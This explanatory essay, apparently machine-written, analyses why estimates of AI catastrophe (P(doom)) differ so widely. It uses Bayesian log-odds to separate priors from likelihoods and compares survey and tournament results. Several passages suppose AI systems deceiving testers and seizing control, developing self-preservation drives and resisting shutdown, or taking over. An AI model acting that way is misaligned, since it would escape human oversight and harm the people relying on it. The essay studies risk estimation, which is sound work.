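# Priors, evidence and the disagreement over the probability of AI catastrophe

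## What does it mean to split a disagreement into priors and likelihoods?

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction, permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. The exact meaning varies from speaker to speaker, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) there is no standard method for estimating it. Specialists give very different answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, starts from the contrast between the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who regards it as effectively zero.

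A gap that wide could come from knowing different facts, from reading the same facts differently, or from opinions people held before they saw the facts. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, lets us compare the effect of reading the facts differently with the effect of those earlier opinions. The calculation uses only multiplication and logarithms.

### Odds, likelihood ratios and bits

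A probability here measures one person's uncertainty. In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, the British statistician Dennis Lindley (2000) explains this with an urn of 100 balls, 20 of them red. If an event seems to someone exactly as uncertain as drawing a red ball at random from that urn, then that person's probability for the event is 20%. Lindley thought it a mistake to speak of "the" probability of anything, because a probability depends on whose it is and what that person knows. This definition suits P(doom), since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

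Odds express the same thing in another form. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, 50% is 1 to 1, and 90% is 9 to 1. To get back to a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. In this form Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are a person's odds before taking some stated evidence into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

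The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, illustrates the likelihood ratio with a die that is either fair or loaded to come up six a third of the time. A fair die shows a six one time in six, so a six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, a ratio of 2. A roll other than six has a probability of 2/3 on the loaded die and 5/6 on the fair one, a ratio of 4/5, which is weak evidence against loading. Someone who starts at 10% for "loaded" (odds of 1 to 9) and then sees a six moves to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting 10%, which is why one can hope to separate priors from likelihoods.

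With several pieces of evidence, the ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit. A probability of 50% is zero bits, 90% is about +3.2 and 99% is about +6.6, while 10% is about −3.2 and 1% is about −6.6. Good calls the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", and in his version of Bayes' rule, "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" gives the final log-odds.

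Scoring evidence this way developed in wartime codebreaking. Good (1979) recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Alan Turing used base-10 logarithms and named the unit the ban, after Banbury, the town where the scoring sheets were printed. Good, who was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, estimated that a tenth of a ban, or deciban, is about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can notice. One bit is roughly three decibans.

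Arbital's online tutorial *Bayes' rule* gives a small example of adding evidence in bits. A traveller expects either Andrew or Betty to meet them at the airport, with even odds. The car is blue, which is half as probable if Betty is driving (−1 bit). It honks, which is four times as probable with Betty (+2 bits). It arrived before the traveller did, which is twice as probable with Betty (+1 bit). The total is +2 bits, which is odds of 4 to 1, or 80% for Betty. The bits can be added only because the three observations are independent given the driver. If Betty tended to run late whenever she took the blue car, the third figure would have to be recalculated to account for the car's colour.

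A probability of exactly zero has log-odds of minus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can shift it. "Effectively zero" is vaguer than it sounds, because it can describe both one chance in a thousand and one in a million, which are about ten bits of evidence apart.

### Subtracting one person from another

Now take two people, A and B, and write the rule out once for each. Both start from their own prior log-odds and add their own reading of every piece of evidence. Subtract A's line from B's:

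gap in final log-odds = gap in prior log-odds + sum of the gaps in log likelihood ratios

This identity holds for any two people who update by Bayes' rule on the same list of evidence, even if they interpret it differently. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, set up the odds form for two people in the same way and point out that their likelihood ratios need not be equal, or even lie on the same side of 1.

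Suppose A starts with a 1% probability of AI catastrophe and reads the evidence as favouring catastrophe by 2:1, while B starts at 30% and reads the same evidence as favouring it by 6:1. A's odds double from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of 2.0%. B's odds increase sixfold from 3:7 to 18:7, a probability of 72%.

| | A | B | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% (−6.6 bits) | 30% (−1.2 bits) | 5.4 |
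| Likelihood ratio | 2 (+1.0 bit) | 6 (+2.6 bits) | 1.6 |
| Posterior | 2.0% (−5.6 bits) | 72% (+1.4 bits) | 7.0 |

So A and B end 7.0 bits apart, and 5.4 of those bits, a little over three quarters, were there before either looked at the evidence. The evidence moved both in the same direction but widened the gap, because B found it stronger.

The final figures alone would not have revealed any of this. B's 72% is equally consistent with a prior of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 126, or with a prior of 72% and evidence that B considers worthless. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and called its authors overconfident. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to the review, objects that the blogger has "approximately no knowledge of the experiences and priors" behind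 the authors' estimates. The arithmetic supports this objection, whether or not the book is right. Splitting a disagreement requires asking people for their priors or likelihood ratios as well as their final probabilities.

A split measured in percentage points, the unit people use to state their estimates, depends on the order of the steps. If A adopts B's prior but keeps a likelihood ratio of 2, A's estimate rises from 2% to 46%. Raising the ratio to 6 then brings it to 72%, which is B's estimate. In this order, priors account for 44 of the 70 points between A and B, and likelihoods account for 26. If A raises the likelihood ratio first, the estimate rises from 2% to just under 6%, and adopting B's prior then brings it to 72%. In that order, priors account for 66 points and likelihoods for 4.

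Neither route is wrong, and they give different answers because the same 1.6 bits of evidence moves a person's probability by 4 points near the bottom of the scale and by 26 points in the middle. Good points out that going from 1/2 to 3/4 takes a likelihood ratio of only 3, while going from 3/4 to certainty, also a shift of a quarter, takes infinite evidence. Averaging the two routes would give priors 55 of the 70 points, but that is a convention for getting a single answer. Measuring in bits avoids the problem, because addition gives the same result in any order.

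Economists have split disagreements among real forecasters in roughly this way. Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, divided experts' disagreement into differences in their initial beliefs, how heavily they weighted those beliefs, and how they interpreted public information. Initial beliefs explained nearly all of the disagreement at the longest horizon, two years ahead, and about 30% at the shortest. Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2020), in *Heterogeneity, Inattention, and Bayesian Updates*, estimated a model in which forecasters have different priors and don't update at every opportunity. Different priors and inattention were enough to produce lasting disagreement in normal times, but not during the crisis.

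These results make splitting disagreement into priors and likelihoods look credible, but they depended on detailed forecasting records. Lahiri and Sheng had a panel of forecasters from several countries, with forecasts of the same fixed target made at many horizons. Nobody has a record like that for AI catastrophe, so the quantities in the identity have to come from asking people directly.

### Where the prior stops and the evidence starts

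A probability is prior or posterior only relative to some body of data, so the word "prior" does not pick out any particular moment. Lindley disliked the term for this reason, since "today's posterior is tomorrow's prior".

Suppose that A's 1% and B's 30% are what the two believed in 2020, and that the evidence in the table is everything they have learned since. Priors then make up 5.4 of the 7.0 bits. Suppose also that both stood at 1% in 2010 and then read the same theoretical arguments about the goals an advanced AI might acquire, which moved B to 30% and left A at 1%. If we count from 2010, priors make up none of the 7.0 bits. The 5.4 bits now come from how the two weighed the arguments, since B treated them as favouring catastrophe by about 42 to 1 and A treated them as neutral, or 1 to 1. The split between priors and likelihoods therefore depends on the starting year, even though A's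 and B's beliefs in every year are the same on both accounts.

The same ambiguity arises in criminal trials. Good observes that the initial probability of guilt is much smaller if one treats the accused as a random person in the world than if one already knows that they live in the village where the crime took place. One can include the address in the prior or treat it as evidence, and the final odds will be the same as long as one doesn't count it twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* also allows a prior to contain broadly empirical facts, such as how common a disease is in the population a patient comes from. A person's prior for AI catastrophe can likewise include a good deal of history, such as a view of how earlier dangerous technologies turned out.

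*The Complexity of Agreement*, a paper on whether Bayesian reasoners can go on disagreeing, suggests that two people who seem to have different priors may have started with the same one and had different experiences since. Taken to the limit, this idea implies that any true difference in priors would have to be present at conception, presumably in DNA. Few people arguing about AI want to go back that far, but a claim such as "three quarters of this disagreement is priors" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which earlier evidence is already included in the priors.

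### Likelihoods as averages over scenarios

Good's die could be loaded in only one way, but "AI causes a catastrophe" covers many stories, which do not all make the same observations probable. To say how probable some piece of evidence is if catastrophe is coming, a person has to average over these stories, weighting each by the prior probability they assign it.

Adding detail to the invented case shows how much this matters. Suppose there are two routes to catastrophe. In the first, AI systems deceive the people in charge of them and seize control. In the second, people use obedient AI systems to do something terrible. The evidence is that testers catch advanced models deceiving them. A and B agree that the chance of this observation was 70% if the world is on the deception route, 10% if it is on the misuse route, and 10% if there will be no catastrophe. Compared with no catastrophe, the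 observation favours the deception route by 7 to 1 and does not favour the misuse route.

A thinks that a catastrophe, if one comes, has a 1 in 6 chance of coming through deception. Giving the ratio of 7 for deception a weight of 1/6, and the ratio of 1 for other routes a weight of 5/6, produces an average likelihood ratio of 2 for A. B puts the chance of deception at 5 in 6, which produces a ratio of 6. These are the ratios in the table. A and B agree about what the evidence means under each specific story, so the 1.6 bits that looked like a difference in how they read the evidence come from different priors about which kind of catastrophe to expect. All 7.0 bits now count as a difference in priors, whereas moving the starting date back to 2010 made them all count as a difference in likelihoods.

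The averaging is standard Bayesian practice. Good describes a theorem on "weighted averages of factors" for hypotheses that combine several simpler ones, and Turing had noticed a special case of it. Averaging also complicates adding up bits. Pieces of evidence that are independent under each narrow scenario are not independent under the broad hypothesis, so nobody can simply reuse their first likelihood ratio for the next observation. Once A has seen models deceive testers, A's probability for the deception route, relative to the misuse route, rises from 1 in 6 to 7 in 12. If a second observation of the same kind is independent of the first within each scenario, A's likelihood ratio rises from 2 for the first observation to 4.5 for the second. B's rises only from 6 to 6.8.

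Jern and colleagues illustrate the same point more neatly with a half-finished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob glance at the board and both see that white is winning. Alice believes Smith has the white pieces and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob believes Jones has them and concludes the opposite. The same position therefore gives them likelihood ratios that favor different players.

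Jern and colleagues apply the idea to an experiment on nuclear power that Plous published in 1991. Supporters and opponents read the same account of a real breakdown that ended without disaster. Supporters came away more confident that nuclear power is safe, and opponents more confident that it is unsafe. Perhaps supporters had always expected breakdowns and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while opponents took any breakdown as a sign that a plant was unsafe. Jern and colleagues claim only that the data cannot rule out this explanation. Biased reading would produce the same result.

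Asking two people about narrower hypotheses can show whether they disagree about priors or likelihoods. If their likelihood ratios converge once the hypotheses are specific enough, they were disagreeing about priors. Some difference may well remain, since Lindley stresses that likelihoods are personal judgements too, and two statisticians can model the same data differently. The questions can also only get so specific, because "no catastrophe" covers every tolerable future, including ones nobody has thought of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the likelihood of evidence under a catch-all of unformulated alternatives can almost never be calculated, so one of the two likelihoods in every ratio about P(doom) rests on a guess.

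### Different information and different questions

The identity assumes that both people have the same evidence and are estimating the probability of the same event. If either assumption fails, the subtraction still produces a number, but a misleading one.

Suppose B relies on an experiment that A has never heard of. A's entry for it is a ratio of 1, or zero bits, so B's whole entry shows up as a difference in likelihoods, even though A might read the experiment exactly as B does if A knew about it. If B saw the experiment before the count began, it shows up as a difference in priors, which is just as misleading. Giving both people the same list of evidence and asking again fixes this.

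Mismatched definitions are harder to spot because the estimates look comparable. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals of its own that conflict with human interests. Asked about the timeframe, the blogger said the estimate ran to "the very distant future". Bentham's Bulldog put catastrophe through human misuse of AI at a separate 8%. If the two kinds of catastrophe do not overlap, the total is 10.6%, and the odds are more than four times as high as for misalignment alone. The 2.6% and 10.6% figures reflect the same person's beliefs but differ by just over 2 bits, which is more than the entire likelihood gap between A and B.

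## How wide is the spread of published estimates, and do they describe the same event?

The best-known estimates are hard to compare for the same reason. Yampolskiy and LeCun usually represent the two ends of the scale, but the figure given for each varies. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, gives Yampolskiy's as 99.99% rather than 99%. The difference is less than one percentage point, but it raises the odds from 99:1 to 9,999:1. That is a shift of 6.7 bits, more than the 5.4 bits between the priors of A and B, the invented pair.

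LeCun declines to give a figure. Scribner reports that LeCun considers any guess a wild one and thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison implies an upper limit, which depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions) gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Someone who agreed with that estimate could give AI catastrophe a 0.5% chance and still call it a lot less likely.

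Between these two, Scribner lists Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%. None of the figures in the list has a deadline, and Scribner notes that people mean different events by "doom". Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a more exact estimate in September 2026. In a post quoted in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Harford points out that this forecast is still hard to score, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

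### What the groups estimated

Surveys and tournaments usually fix the event and the deadline in advance. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and specialists spend several months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. The AI results that Rose Hadshar and the institute published come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The tournament counted any fall in world population below 5,000 as "extinction" and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as "catastrophe". Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

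In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a broader group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results. The organisers asked about a catastrophe on the tournament's scale, but under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches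 or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Who | When | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
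| XPT AI experts | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (median), range 5–95% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% (median) |

### Disagreement inside the groups

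Probabilities of 1% and 90% differ by a factor of 891 in odds, or 9.8 bits. To move from 1% to 90%, a person would need evidence that doubled the odds almost ten times.

The Summit attendees' answers alone spanned most of that range, from 5% to 95%, which is a factor of 361 in odds, or 8.5 bits. A range depends entirely on the two most extreme answers, so the middle half is a better guide. It ran from 14% to 50%, or 2.6 bits, which is still a lot for people who do similar work and have mostly heard the same arguments. They agreed more closely about timing. Half of them named a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected it sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timing account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates.

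The tournament participants were much further apart. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted their forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 to annual rates. Converted back to probabilities by 2100, the middle 90% of the non-zero answers run from about one in a million to 37%, a gap of 19 bits. The medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts are only 3.0 bits apart. Arguments over whether to trust "the experts" or "the superforecasters" therefore concern a small part of the disagreement, because members of each group differ from one another by far more than the two medians do. The subtraction of priors and likelihoods also works only for individual people, so it can't be applied to the medians.

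The 19 bits also need some discounting. Much of that distance is between very small probabilities, and it is doubtful that anyone can tell by introspection whether they believe one in ten thousand or one in a million. Seven of the 163 respondents, six of them superforecasters, gave a probability of exactly zero. Grilo had to exclude their answers and supposes they meant "astronomically low". The tournament's organisers wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that researchers have long known tiny probability estimates to be unstable. People tend to treat a remote possibility as zero until someone asks them to think about it, and then they overestimate its probability.

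Tournament participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and biological threats, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This pattern hints at where the spread comes from. Facts about AI can't explain why someone gives a higher figure for biological threats, but a general sense of how fragile the world is could explain both figures, and so could a habit of giving larger or smaller numbers.

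### Extinction, mass death or loss of control

In the tournament, the same people estimated the probability of two events, so the results show directly how much the choice of event matters. The superforecasters' median was 2.5 bits higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction, and the experts' was 2.1 bits higher. These differences are nearly as large as the gap between the two groups, which was 3.0 bits for extinction and 2.6 for mass death. Comparing the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction with the experts' 12% for mass death gives an apparent disagreement of 5.2 bits, almost half of which comes from the difference between the events.

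Lowering the severity threshold further has a larger effect. In late 2025, researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts about the five years to 2030. The result that drew most attention, which Scribner charts, was a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities if companies and governments carry on as they are. The LEAP experts, asked about a catastrophe by the same year, gave a median of 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. The 21.5% estimate is 8.4 bits above the slow-progress figure and 4.8 bits above the rapid-progress one.

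"Catastrophic" in the 272-expert study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable harm to something like democracy. The LEAP threshold is more than 800 million deaths. A single very destructive cyberattack could meet the first definition without killing anyone. Some of the gap between the estimates may be real disagreement, since different people answered the two sets of questions, but the definitions must account for much of it.

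Superforecasters usually give lower probabilities than experts, but they gave a higher one when asked about smaller disasters. LEAP's organisers also asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, a difference of half a bit in log-odds. In 2022, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction, so a low estimate of extinction evidently doesn't require much confidence that AI will be safe. In their written reasons, the LEAP forecasters disagreed over whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

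"Disempowerment" is the hardest of these words to define, and the Summit attendees interpreted it differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad". Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans of today's kind were around. A third put the boundary at humanity deliberately handing over to a successor species that kept many of its values. Two attendees could therefore give the same future the same probability and still report different numbers, because only one of them counts it as disempowerment. Nobody knows how many of the 8.5 bits come from differences like this.

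Some estimates are for a takeover by AI systems, which is a different event from extinction. In the online discussion of the Summit results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time, allowing up to 300 years for the extinction to happen. Multiplying the two gives just under 9% for extinction. The same beliefs could therefore be reported as 35% or 9%, which are 2.5 bits apart. Some definitions would also exclude many takeovers. The institute's 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts counted only extinction or a collapse in population or economic output lasting a million years, so a takeover that left some humans alive amid a booming machine economy would not have qualified.

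### Deadlines and conditions

Time limits affect the gap between groups as well as the size of the estimates. Hadshar reports the tournament medians for extinction caused by AI at three dates. Hadshar also reports answers from a follow-up survey, in which the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as that would.

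| AI extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 7.6 |
| By 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 5.2 |
| By 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 3.0 |
| By 2100 (follow-up respondents only) | 0.225% | 2% | 3.2 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 2.7 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 1.3 |

In percentage points, the gap between the groups is smallest for 2030, at 0.02 points. In bits, it is largest for 2030 and narrows with later deadlines. This is what one would expect if the groups disagree more about when the danger arrives than about how great it eventually is, because a disagreement about timing widens the gap in bits most when the deadline is near.

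In the last three rows, assuming AGI by 2070 narrows the gap by only about half a bit. Extending the forecast by a century narrows it by another 1.4 bits, because the superforecasters' median triples while the experts' hardly changes. The superforecasters seem to have doubted that AGI would come soon and also expected any disaster to take longer after it came. I would not rely on the exact figures, since fewer than 25 experts answered, several of the medians are round numbers, and the follow-up question did not define "extinction".

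Economists who write about AI distinguish between conditional and unconditional estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses p(doom) for the probability of extinction within this century and p(doom|TAI) for the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving this century, and extinction a 50% chance if it does, can truthfully report either 50% (conditional) or 15% (unconditional), a difference of 2.5 bits in log-odds.

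LEAP's 2% and 10% are both conditional, so neither is the experts' overall estimate. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in an earlier wave gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for a middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, weighting the three scenarios by these probabilities gives an overall estimate of roughly 4% to 8%. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages with medians, and because the organisers later corrected an error in how they framed the scenario question.

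Hubinger's estimate stands out more when the deadlines are compared. The tournament's AI experts gave extinction a 1.1% chance by 2050, and its superforecasters gave it 0.03%. Hubinger gives it more than 10% by about 2036, which is at least 3.3 bits above the experts and 8.5 bits above the superforecasters, in far less time. However, the tournament closed in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and its participants might well answer differently now.

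At the other extreme, the 2023 study also covered the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human wellbeing was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. These medians are only 0.6 bits apart, but the organisers had broadened the event as well as extended the time limit.

### Percentages or odds

The wording of a question can matter more than any of this. The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample example probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused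 by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Each of these drops is more than 19 bits, about twice the distance between 1% and 90%, though no fact about AI had changed. The organisers altered both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the drops. Either way, most of the graduates are very unlikely to have had a settled probability for the survey to measure.

It would be wrong to apply the same discount to the specialists. In the comments below the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, guessed that the tournament's main participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That guess is plausible, but even an effect one tenth as large, measured in bits, would change the odds by a factor of almost four.

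The experts also had anchors, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the probability of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had taken the published figures of around 10% as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to look more extreme.

### Who answers

Every group median also depends on who was willing to take part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Differences between the two groups' medians may therefore partly reflect differences in social circles and patience.

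The Summit's organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work. A critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by prominent holders of those ideas, and then polled the attendees. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but didn't address the complaint about invitations. The 25% is best read as the view of people who chose to work on these risks.

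Respondents can also be selected after they answer. Because nobody could check forecasts for 2100 in time to award prizes, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers. Among the fifth of AI experts who did this best, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. That is 3.7 bits lower, but the top fifth consisted of five people. Hadshar adds that the superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time comparing forecasts.

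People who think the question is misconceived rarely appear in these figures. LeCun, for example, is left out of every average because he refuses to name a number, whereas people who think about AI catastrophe every day usually have a percentage ready. Published estimates therefore probably lean towards concern, though no one knows by how much.

Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts instead of people. The systems put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures are fairly close to the LEAP experts' medians, but the systems were trained on human writing, so their forecasts are hardly an independent check on human opinion.

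The difference between the two expert panels' estimates may reflect a change in the sample, not a change of mind. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. In 2026 the LEAP experts gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe of the same size by the same date, even assuming rapid progress. The first figure comes from about 30 people recruited from a pool with close ties to effective altruism, and the second from a much larger panel with a broader membership. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that experts grew calmer during four years in which AI advanced very quickly. Only repeated answers from the same people could show whether anyone had changed their mind.

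## Do people disagree because they have seen different evidence?

If people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe differed only because they had seen different evidence, the differences would disappear once everyone had seen all of it. Nobody has tested this with the full range of people who argue about AI. But researchers have measured what some of them know, and have twice given people new material to see whether their opinions changed.

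### What AI experts know about AI safety

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and received 111 replies (about 10%). Most of the addresses belonged to people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and rated their agreement with nine statements about AI from 1 to 5.

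One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it is more likely to succeed if it has plenty of resources and nobody switches it off. In arguments for catastrophe, the idea explains how a system could become dangerous without anyone giving it a hostile goal. 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The survey's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which is too low.

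The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could always switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view thought that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People with the tool view wanted artificial general intelligence sooner and knew less about the safety literature.

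Familiarity was linked to concern, but only modestly. People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Some other contrasts look larger. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

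Whether people know a term is also a poor measure of whether they have considered the idea. Most respondents didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Safety researchers agreed with this only slightly more than academics did, averaging 3.7 and 3.4 out of 5. The two groups differed much more on whether we can always turn AI off, averaging 1.3 and 2.9. So the academics came close to safety researchers on the conclusion drawn from instrumental convergence, but were more hopeful about what people could do in response.

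### Does reading cause concern, or concern cause reading?

Field leans towards thinking that the arguments persuade people who encounter them, and suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature. On this account, a machine-learning researcher who learned why a capable system might resist being switched off would become more worried. Part of the disagreement would then come from differences in information, which teaching would reduce.

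The same correlation would appear if concern came before familiarity. Someone who finds AI catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to read papers about preventing it, while someone who is already alarmed may make a career of preventing it. The sceptics' unfamiliarity would then be a result of their low estimates, and teaching them the vocabulary would change those estimates very little. A third factor could also produce both familiarity and concern. Field cites a distinction between people who reason from existing systems and people who reason about the limits of very advanced ones, and a preference for the second approach could lead someone both to read the safety literature and to worry.

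Field's recruitment makes the correlation harder to interpret. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample and averaged about 1.7 points lower than everyone else on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. If they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence on its five-step scale, the difference between the two groups would by itself produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference within any profession. Field's averages for safety researchers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions, so a few graduates of one fellowship may account for most of the correlation.

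But the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning itself, especially its harder topics. That might explain their high estimates, if unfamiliarity with safety research can explain sceptics' low ones.

To test cause more directly, Field ran an experiment within the survey, randomly giving each respondent one of four short readings. One was an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might be hard to control. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of where AI is heading. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies in general, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI misuse that mentioned neither general intelligence nor extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

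Participants' answers shifted slightly towards concern after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics are only missing the arguments. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more on the five-point scale. The reading also took less than five minutes, and few people change their minds about anything important in that time.

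### A lecture at Harvard

More exposure to the arguments had a clearer effect. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

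About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey before and after. They chose a range for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 61% of the audience didn't change their answer. In log-odds, the rise in the mean is about 0.4 bits.

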